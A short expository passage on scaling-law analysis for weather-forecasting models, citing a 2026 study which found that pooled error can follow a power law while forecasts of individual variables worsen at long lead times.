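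Averages can also hide forecasts that do not improve with scale. Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026), in *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, studied weather models trained to forecast 71 variables six hours ahead, and iterated their forecasts out to ten days. The error pooled over all variables could follow a power law while forecasts of many individual variables deteriorated at long lead times. A developer who needs one variable a week ahead should fit the formula to that variable's error at that lead time, because neither the one-step loss nor the pooled average is a reliable substitute.
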